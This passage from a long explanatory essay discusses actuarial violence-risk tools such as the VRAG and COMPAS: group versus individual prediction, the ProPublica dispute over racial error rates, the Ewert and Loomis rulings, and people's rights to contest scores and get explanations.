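|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 41 | 27 to 44% | about 35% |
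| 1,000 | 350 | 32 to 38% | about 35% |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 34 to 36% | about 35% |

With more data, researchers can measure a group's rate as precisely as they like and still be unable to predict what one member will do. Imrey and Dawid compare this to tossing a coin, where the chance of tails is known to be 50% but nobody can predict the next toss. If someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, people would at least consider protective action.

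Some men in the band may also be much more dangerous than others, for reasons the VRAG leaves out. Imrey and Dawid imagine one group in which everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending, and another in which 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers pick two people at random from either group, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, 48% that one does and 16% that neither does. A study that observes each person once will therefore get the same results from both groups, and cannot show how much risk varies between individuals.

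Researchers could estimate each person's own risk by observing the same people many times, as doctors do with migraines. One project came close by interviewing 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other events in their lives. But a court cannot release the woman repeatedly to see how often she attacks her brother, so the hospital uses the group's 30% rate as its best guess about her. A psychiatrist's estimate has the same limitation, so this is not a reason to prefer it.

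*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) uses a story about pennies to show that group figures can guide a single decision. Two sisters bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, with numbers that match the VRAG's nine bands. A ticket pays a dollar if the next penny comes from the Denver mint. After 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister thinks a ticket is worth about 17 cents, which is a sensible price even for a single draw. The other would pay slightly more because she knows the share of Denver pennies rises steadily from jar to jar. Mossman concludes that the purpose of assessing risk is to decide what to do when the outcome is uncertain.

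That seems right, but the sisters bear the losses from their own bad bets. When a hospital wrongly judges a patient to be dangerous, the patient suffers most of the harm. This is a reason to set a high threshold for detention, and it doesn't depend on margins of error.

A better statistical objection to these tools is that two of them may classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to prefer either, as Imrey and Dawid note. The woman belongs to many groups, including women of her age, patients with her diagnosis and people who have threatened a relative, and each group has its own rate of violence. If one tool puts her risk at 30% and another at 12%, the court should hear both figures.

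An assessor may also put someone in the wrong band. The VRAG's developers wrote in a 2008 letter, *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, that the chance of being wrong by more than one band is below 5%. But an error of one band can matter a lot, because the rate of violence rises from 17% in the fourth band to 35% in the fifth.

### How individual a clinical judgment is

The lawyer might reply that a psychiatrist who has interviewed the woman at least has evidence about her. But if the psychiatrist finds her threats alarming, that is because of what earlier patients did after making threats, or what studies of such patients found. Frederick Schauer has long argued that evidence that seems to be about an individual rests on generalisations of this kind. The legal scholars David Faigman and Christopher Slobogin, writing with John Monahan about expert testimony, make the related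 point that scientists mostly study groups while courts must decide about individuals.

Eyewitness testimony is also partly statistical. Enoch and colleagues compare testimony from a witness who identifies buses correctly about 70% of the time with evidence that one company runs about 70% of the buses in the area. A court that relied on either would be wrong about 30% of the time.

*Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* describes a continuum of methods from unstructured clinical judgment to fully actuarial tools, with partly structured methods between them. On this view, clinical judgment is more individual than a score only by degree, but the difference can matter. The VRAG uses twelve facts, while a psychiatrist can also consider that a patient has just broken both legs. Imrey and Dawid doubt that many people would insist on ignoring a physical incapacity because a tool leaves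 it out. They say it is an empirical question whether clinicians' adjustments generally improve on a good score, and the long record of comparisons between clinicians and formulas is not encouraging.

A reasonable rule would require the hospital to look for important facts that the score omits, and to let the woman point them out, without assuming that the psychiatrist's overall impression is more accurate than the score. In State v. Loomis, the court allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing but said they could not be the deciding factor.

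### Which facts may fairly count

A narrower objection is that predictions from group data can justify coercion only if they rest on certain kinds of fact. Suppose the woman's score is 30% mainly because she threatened her brother last week. A man of 20 on the same ward also has a score of 30%, mainly because of his age and postcode. If both scores are well calibrated, the formula based on the harms of error treats the two patients alike.

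One reason to treat the man and the woman differently is that asking him whether he has recently threatened anyone could change his estimated risk, while her score already takes her threats into account. Suppose that 40 of every 100 men like him have recently threatened someone, and that 24 of those 40 go on to cause harm, compared with six of the other 60. The overall rate is 30%, but it is 60% for men who have made threats and 10% for men who have not. If the threshold is 25%, a hospital that acts on the overall rate alone will detain all 100 men, although a short interview would have cleared 60 of them.

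Suppose the hospital has made every reasonable inquiry and the man's risk is still 30%. Accuracy no longer distinguishes the two patients, but the incentive argument does. The woman could have kept her score down by not threatening anyone, while the man could do nothing about his age and probably little about where he lived. In 1979, the law professor Barbara Underwood discussed the difference between predictors that people control and those they do not. More recently, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen has argued that people should be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts through their own choices.

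This contrast is weaker in psychiatry than in criminal law. If a delusion led the woman to make the threats, she may not have been able to stop herself, and the prospect of detention would not have deterred her. Her threats are still better grounds for concern, because the same delusion could cause an attack. Knowing about them also lets staff treat the delusion, lets her brother stay somewhere else for a while, and gives the hospital a way to tell when the danger has passed. The man can only wait to get older, because his age and postcode give staff no condition to treat and no particular person to warn.

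A rule that excluded every fact a person cannot change would be too broad. A man cannot undo an assault he committed ten years ago, but he could have chosen not to commit it, so it is fairer to count that assault than his father's conviction. Problems at primary school, one of the VRAG's factors, are harder to classify. They concern the man's own conduct, but few people would hold a 40-year-old responsible for how he behaved at seven.

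Leaving out age can also lead the hospital to detain people whose risk is below its threshold. Suppose that among men with a certain criminal record, the younger half have a 30% risk and the older half have a 10% risk. A tool that ignores age gives all of them 20%, so with a threshold of 15%, the hospital would detain the older men too.

One compromise is to let age lower a score but never raise it, so that the older men's scores drop to 10% and the younger men's stay at 20%. With a threshold of 15%, the younger men could still complain that older men with the same record are released, but nobody would be kept in hospital unless his record alone put him over the threshold. With a threshold of 25%, the hospital would release the younger men despite their 30% risk, and some of them would hurt someone. Imrey and Dawid leave such trade-offs to social policy, since statistics cannot settle them.

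Postcode is harder to remove because other facts, such as how often the police have stopped someone, can carry much of the same information. Imrey and Dawid cite the law professor Sonja Starr's concern that statistical tools can embed discrimination in computer code. That concern is partly about measured error rates for different racial groups.

It may be impossible to sort a machine learning model's inputs by hand. The Danish model has more than 1,800 predictors, and some record what other people did to the patient. A hospital could instead recalculate the woman's score using only her own recent conduct and present condition, with average values for everything else. If the new score falls below the threshold, the case for detaining her depends on facts she may have been unable to avoid.

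## Unequal error rates between groups

A tool that doesn't use race in its calculation can still wrongly flag people of one race more often than people of another. This became a public controversy in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in State v. Loomis.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80, then dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

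One pair of cases is weak evidence, because a tool with an AUC below 0.7 will often rank two people in the wrong order. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides better evidence by comparing the scores of Broward County defendants with their arrests over the next two years. It counts anyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
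|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share flagged, among people not arrested again) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged, among people arrested again) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (share arrested again, among people flagged) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the vendor (now Equivant), replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both races, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants were arrested again whether they were Black or white. Both were right about their own measure. A judge can use Northpointe's measure to decide how much to worry about a flagged defendant, while ProPublica's is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend is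 flagged anyway. Comparing the AUC for each race would not have revealed this conflict, because it was about 0.62 for both.

The gap widened when ProPublica raised its cut-off score, which some critics thought was too low, and flagged only people who scored 8 or more. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied a cut-off date, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, but it made the flags look more reliable than they were. Assuming those two rates did not change, about 52% of flagged people reoffended, not the 61% that ProPublica reported.

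### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no tool could have provided together. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group is correctly flagged. For each person correctly flagged, (1 − PPV) / PPV people are wrongly flagged, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who would not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

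Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4).

| Base rate | Would reoffend | Correct flags | False flags | Would not reoffend | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 700 | 17% |

A harmless person in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though nobody has treated the groups differently. To equalise the false positive rates, the tool would have to miss more reoffenders in that group or become less reliable in the other. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if every flag is correct, because both false positive rates are then zero, but no tool for predicting violence comes close to that.

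The base rates don't explain the whole gap in Broward County. COMPAS also missed a far smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones. If it had missed 48% of reoffenders in both groups, with the same base rates and predictive values, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33% under the formula instead of 45%, still well above the 23% for white defendants.

Equal false positive rates may not be the right goal. Suppose the police arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS gave them all low scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to about 29%, although nobody would be better off and 1,000 people would have been arrested needlessly.

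Some of COMPAS's other defenders preferred calibration as a test, but a calibrated tool can still be unfair. Suppose a hospital's tool divides white patients into two equal groups, with risks of 10% and 50%, but lacks the data to separate Black patients and gives them all their average risk of 30%. The scores are calibrated for both races. If the hospital detains everyone who scores above 25%, it will detain half of the white patients and all of the Black patients, including many whose actual risk is 10%.

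A single favorable measure is therefore not enough to rule out unequal error rates. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found lower validity for defendants of color. The review relied on predictive value, so it could have missed error-rate gaps like the one ProPublica found.

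### When the base rates are wrong

The formula takes base rates as given, but in the COMPAS data these are rates of arrest, not of offending. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, police arrest 30% of the people a tool flags. If they catch three-quarters of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and half in the other, then 40% of flagged people in the first actually offended, compared with 60% in the second. The tool is therefore much harsher on people in the heavily policed neighbourhood, even though its flags look equally reliable when measured by arrests.

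Suppose a model that predicts aggression by patients on psychiatric wards has a false positive rate of 4% for white patients and 7% for Black patients. For every 1,000 patients in each group who would not become aggressive, it would wrongly flag 40 white patients and 70 Black patients.

Different base rates could produce a gap of this size. If the model's flags were equally reliable for white and Black patients, and it missed the same share of aggressive patients in both groups, the formula implies that the odds of recorded aggression were 1.75 times as high for Black patients. Base rates of 16% for Black patients and 10% for white patients, for example, would give roughly that ratio.

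A record of aggression depends on staff as well as on the patient. A nurse decides whether shouting counts as an incident, and whether to talk to the patient or call for help to restrain him. *Appraising risk factors of aggression in children and adolescents* (2023) found higher odds of aggressive incidents among young psychiatric inpatients of African descent. These patients may have been in greater distress, staff may have interpreted the same behavior differently, or both. A model trained on incident records can't distinguish between these explanations.

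A model can also predict a staff decision directly, as the Danish model of involuntary admission does, and so learn the habits of staff. *Bias discovery in machine learning models for mental health* used records from a Dutch psychiatry department to predict which patients would receive benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It found that gender unexpectedly affected the predictions and treated this as bias.

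### Ewert v. Canada

Canada's prison service had not even checked whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five of the tools, including the VRAG and a psychopathy checklist. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and the service had considered some of his results when deciding on his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

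A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, and that an actuarial score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. Seven of the nine judges disagreed. They thought the government's defence of the tools as objective and scientifically testable was all the more reason to expect the service to test them.

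In the most important part of the ruling, the Supreme Court held that Ewert did not have to show that the tools were likely to give false results. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against him for lack of such evidence. His expert, Stephen Hart, who had also argued that the VRAG's margins of error made it useless for individuals, testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools, but he could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. The Supreme Court considered whether the service had taken reasonable steps and found that it had not. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and had stopped using some other tools on Indigenous prisoners after studying them, but it had done no research on these five.

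This division of the burden seems right. A prisoner can point out that nobody has tested a tool on people like him, but he cannot run the study himself because he has no access to thousands of other prisoners' files. The two dissenting judges thought that the statute only required the service to keep accurate records of the scores, and that Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead.

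Ewert lost his constitutional claims largely because he had no proof that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, so he could not show that using them was arbitrary or discriminatory under the Canadian Charter. The Court declared that the service had broken the statute. It said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it must at least research whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, the service might have to change how it used them or stop. The declaration did not change any decision about Ewert. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, he would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge one.

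The case has had some influence on sentencing. In R v Natomagan, an Alberta appeal court repeated the Federal Court's remark in *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) that a risk score sticks to an offender "like a branding". The problem also extends beyond the five tools. Leitch argues in *The Constitutionality of Classification* that some of the 12 items in the scale Canadian prisons use to set security levels do not predict anything useful, particularly for Indigenous prisoners. None of this involved machine learning, and according to D'Andrea and Christian (2025), in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, Canadian criminal justice was not yet using AI risk tools. But the statute covers "any information" about a prisoner that the service uses, which would presumably include a neural network's prediction.

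Ewert requires the prison service to investigate but does not settle which measure of fairness it should use. The service could find that scores are calibrated for Indigenous prisoners but that their false positive rate is much higher than other prisoners'. The majority said that prison officials "must abandon the assumption" that identical treatment is always fair, which suggests that calibration alone might not be enough.

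### Remedies

The most direct way to equalise false positive rates is to use a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a hospital detains white patients whose risk is above 25% and Black patients whose risk is above 50%. By the formula for weighing the two kinds of error, the hospital is treating a missed harm as three times as bad as a wrongful detention for white patients, but only equally bad for Black patients. A white patient with a 40% risk could fairly ask why he is detained when a Black patient with the same risk is not. The Black patient's family could also object, since relatives are often the people in danger and the hospital is giving them less protection. A US court would probably treat the policy as racial discrimination.

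Separate thresholds are easier to defend if they correct a known error in the scores. In the policing example, suppose a court wants to act only when the true risk of offending is at least 60%. This corresponds to a 45% risk of arrest in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a 30% risk in the other. Using both thresholds would treat people with the same true risk alike. But nobody knows exactly what share of offenders the police catch, so the correction could easily be too large or too small.

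Another remedy is to remove the inputs that seem to cause the problem. Removing race would not change COMPAS or similar tools, which already leave it out, and other inputs carry some of the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger, so a tool that gives younger people higher scores will give Black defendants higher scores on average. Removing a group characteristic can also hurt the group that the removal is meant to protect. In ProPublica's data, 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

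Medicine has better evidence on what happens when developers remove race from a model. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary tract infection. Its developers had replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infections. The new version came closer to identifying the same share of infected children in both racial groups. It also changed many recommendations. Among Black children, 27 were newly recommended a catheter and seven no longer were.

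However, when the researchers estimated how good or bad the results would be for the children, the gap between the groups did not change significantly. The comparison included only 292 children, which may have been too few to detect a real improvement, and the developers had added two inputs as well as removing one. Still, the comparison shows that more equal predictions do not guarantee more equal results for patients. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a similar partial success. Of five ways to reduce bias in a model of postpartum depression, removing race was preferred. It narrowed the gaps in error rates, but white and non-white patients at one medical centre still had different chances of being flagged.

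If the records are biased, better outcome measures would address the cause. A hospital could interview patients and their families about violence instead of relying on incident notes, or ask reviewers to classify descriptions of incidents without knowing the patient's race. This is slow and expensive, and reviewers would still depend on what the nurse chose to write down. Even with perfect records, if poverty or worse access to treatment makes patients in one group violent more often, that group will have a higher base rate and the fairness measures will still conflict.

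The last option is to use the tool only to offer help. Chouldechova notes that her analysis of harm assumes a high score leads to a harsher penalty, whereas US federal courts use one tool to direct efforts to reduce risk. If a flag leads to a voluntary appointment or help with housing, a false positive does the person little harm. But the unequal error rates can then disadvantage the other group. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer help, 48% of white reoffenders would not have been offered it, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. Accepting an offer can also become a condition of going home, and the hospital still has to decide whom to detain.

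Offering help is the best use for a tool whose error rates differ between groups for reasons nobody understands. This use avoids locking people up because of that difference and gives researchers time to collect better data on outcomes. If those data show that the scores overstate one group's risk, the developers should correct the scores, because a correction based on evidence is easier to justify than a threshold chosen to make the error rates match.

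### Whether human decisions are more equal

Refusing to use a tool with unequal error rates leaves the decision to doctors and judges, whose error rates may be even more unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments and court records in which judges and jurors seem to favour members of their own group. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions and found that an algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities. In laboratory comparisons, however, human predictions are sometimes as fair as an algorithm's and sometimes less fair.

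Psychiatric News (2024) reports a study of nurses who used a checklist to predict aggression by psychiatric patients over the next 24 hours. Their ratings were correct in 76% of cases, but before adjustment for other factors they were much less accurate for Black patients, patients brought in by police and patients in supported or unstable housing. The checklist includes items such as irritability and a negative attitude, which leave room for prejudice. But most of the correct ratings were low-risk ratings for patients who stayed calm, so accuracy would also tend to be lower in any group with more recorded incidents. Nobody can tell from overall accuracy alone whether nurses wrongly predicted aggression more often for Black patients than for others.

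A tool that predicts better in a simulation may not make real decisions fairer. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who saw an algorithm's advice made fewer false positive errors for both Black and white defendants, but the advice's effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. A 2024 review of 21 studies found little evidence that risk tools had unequal effects by race or ethnicity in practice, though few of the studies were of high quality.

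A hospital could compare the tool with its own doctors by asking them to write down a probability before they see the score, then calculating error rates for both in each group. It would still not know what detained patients would have done if released, and its records would still reflect staff conduct. The hospital could also rerun the tool on the same file with only the patient's postcode changed, which it cannot do with a doctor who has already met her.

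## The right to contest a score

Rerunning a tool with one fact changed can help a patient only if she knows which facts it used and can get the wrong ones corrected. Suppose the woman's doctor tells her that her score is high because of two earlier admissions and an assault on another patient, and she says she has never assaulted anyone. The doctor may well believe her, but he can't edit the entry because it came from another hospital. Her score stays the same, and knowing the reasons for it brings her no closer to going home.

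Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a score and have the decision changed. Transparency, which lets outsiders see how a tool works, does not guarantee contestability. The Dutch OXREC tool had a public formula and still gave people wrong scores for years. People also don't always need much transparency to contest a score. For example, a detained woman might win her release without seeing the formula if her doctor could have an assault entry in her record checked and her score recalculated the same afternoon.

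### What a person must be able to challenge

There are five things the woman might need to dispute.

| Open to challenge | What she might argue | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The input data | Another patient committed the assault | The entries behind her score |
| The tool's validity | Its flags are usually wrong at this hospital | The results of local tests |
| Its fit to her | The brother she threatened has moved abroad | The factors the tool uses, and the kind of patients its developers studied |
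| The threshold | A 20% risk does not make harm "likely" | The cut-off and the reasons for it |
| The weight given to the score | The doctor had no other reason to keep her | The doctor's written reasons |

The woman can say as well as anyone whether she hit someone or where her brother lives. But she cannot test a tool from a hospital ward, and a badly validated tool or a badly chosen threshold affects every patient who gets a score. It makes more sense to argue about the validation and the threshold once, on behalf of all patients, than at each patient's hearing.

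### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a challenge to a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

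Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS scores to sentence him violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the scores' accuracy, because the vendor, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. The scores described a group, but he had a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three claims. On secrecy, it noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested Loomis (12 times). He could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. On group data, the court said that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but a judge who weighs the score with other factors is still sentencing the individual. On sex, the court held that including it makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not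 shown that the judge relied on his sex. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex because the method was secret.

The court's answer on secrecy deals mainly with the input data. Loomis could point out a wrong arrest count, but he could not show how much it had raised his score or whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of its own. In Ewert, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a prison service had broken the law by a similar failure to validate its tools, while the Wisconsin court required only a warning that the study was missing.

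The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions. He may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it cannot be the deciding factor on supervision. He must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to state these limits, along with five cautions:

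- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
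- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing.

The limits are hard to enforce. Citing a score as a reason to rule out probation looks very much like using it to decide whether to imprison someone. But the judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can make this claim, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it.

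A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the cautions would not make judges suitably sceptical, partly because they do not specify how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. An error rate, such as the share of flagged people who are not arrested again, would be more useful. The cautions are also the same in every report, so they cannot help a judge identify which defendants' scores are wrong. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

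Some of the justices had reservations too, although none dissented. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court did not understand it. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

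### One wrong answer

A person who can read the answers behind a score may still be unable to get a mistake corrected. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board refused to release in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He had a high COMPAS score, and when he went through the answers, he found that someone had wrongly answered yes to a question about whether he had notable disciplinary problems. He struggled to get the answer corrected, and because the weights were secret, he could not show the board how much it affected his score. The board released him in 2017, after a later hearing.

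Rodríguez had the access to his answers that the Wisconsin court considered sufficient for Loomis. He also needed someone with the power to correct the answer, and a second score calculated from the corrected version. Rerunning COMPAS would have shown the effect of the mistake without revealing the formula. (A vendor might worry that a rival could reconstruct the formula from enough reruns, but one prisoner correcting one answer poses little threat.)

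### Evidence rules and Rule 707

A court can also keep out unreliable evidence. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific testimony. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 of the federal evidence rules now requires whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony is probably reliable and that the expert has applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. Many states have similar tests.

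These questions suit risk tools well, but courts often don't ask them when someone's liberty is at stake. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider the point because evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules of evidence also do not apply at sentencing or in bail decisions. In commitment hearings the rules may formally apply, but courts still cite Barefoot, decided ten years before Daubert, for the idea that doubts about a prediction affect its weight but not its admissibility. The judge often sits without a jury, so there is less pressure to exclude evidence, and a court-appointed lawyer may lack the time or money to find an expert. As a result, a drug company sued for damages can get better protection from weak science than a patient facing months in hospital.

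If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, the judge can examine the method under Rule 702, but it is unclear what rule applies when a witness with no expertise repeats the software's output. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In the woman's case, a nurse might tell the judge that the computer rates her as high risk.

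Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. The current draft appears in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a May 2026 memorandum by the judge who chairs the committee. A party offering AI output would have to show that it met the same standard as expert testimony, notify the other side beforehand, and ordinarily have an expert explain the system. Judges would normally consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can access it. If nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although validation studies showing a low error rate might justify admitting it. Tools that predict violence might not meet that condition, since most of the people they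 flag do not become violent.

As of late 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft. Some public commenters thought there was no problem yet to solve, while the ACLU and others replied that courts were already seeing AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. The advisory committee decided in May not to proceed for now, and the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. An October symposium was due to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

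The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Bellin would instead extend it to statements by AI, with exceptions for the more trustworthy ones. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, and it might not help the woman even if it took effect. It would apply at federal trials, but sentencing is exempt and most commitment hearings take place under state law. States often copy the federal rules, so a similar rule could eventually apply to some of those hearings.

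### Ratings that depend on who is paying

An arrest count is fairly easy to check, but many tools also use ratings that require someone's judgment. Murrie and colleagues (2013) tested how much these ratings depend on which side hires the expert. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts used two common instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist has the assessor rate traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R estimates the risk of sexual reoffending mostly from facts like age and earlier convictions.

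Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was generally larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which relies more on the scorer's judgment. Because the researchers assigned the sides, lawyers could not have produced the difference by picking sympathetic experts. The gap may be wider in court, where lawyers do pick their experts and work with them for much longer. The result was an average and does not mean that every expert was biased.

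A fixed formula does not remove this problem if one of its inputs is an assessor's rating. The VRAG includes the Psychopathy Checklist score, which runs from 0 to 40. Raising that score from 34 to 35 adds eight points to the VRAG total, and most of the VRAG's risk bands are seven points wide. One slightly harsher judgment about remorse could therefore move a man into a higher band, even if the arithmetic is correct.

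For tools like this, the person's lawyer needs to see the rating for each item and the evidence behind it. A second assessor who does not know which side asked for the rating, or what the first assessor concluded, would be a better safeguard than two experts who both know who is paying them. In a commitment case, the psychiatrist who rates the woman often works for the hospital that wants to keep her, and she may have no expert of her own. A language model that rated the items from her file would have no information about who was paying unless someone included it, but its ratings would still depend on notes written by the hospital's staff.

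### Explanation rights in Europe

European law gives people a stronger right to information. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the logic behind the assessment, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce it because they thought the firm had already said enough.

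In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the firm had to give the customer a concise, intelligible explanation of how it had actually used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the firm might satisfy the duty by explaining how much different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is what Rodríguez needed to know about his disciplinary record. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a much better solution than the one in Loomis, where no judge saw the formula.

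The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It covers automated decisions as defined in Article 22, so it may not apply if a doctor really does make up her own mind. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers only systems on a list of high-risk uses, which includes police tools that assess the risk of reoffending but has no entry for psychiatric detention.

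Neither the right to an explanation nor the right to contest a score changes a decision by itself. The Court of Justice tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the result, but someone still has to hear the challenge. A few years of litigation are a nuisance for a customer who wants a phone contract, but too slow to help a detained patient, who would have gone home long before the court ruled.

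### Ontario's recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October, pays more attention to the practical means of challenging AI. Its 29 recommendations include mandatory public disclosure of AI use in criminal justice, impact assessments designed for these systems and continuous auditing, according to *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026). The Commission also wants the province to set these requirements in law. According to the report, no Canadian government has yet enacted laws on the use of AI by police or criminal courts.

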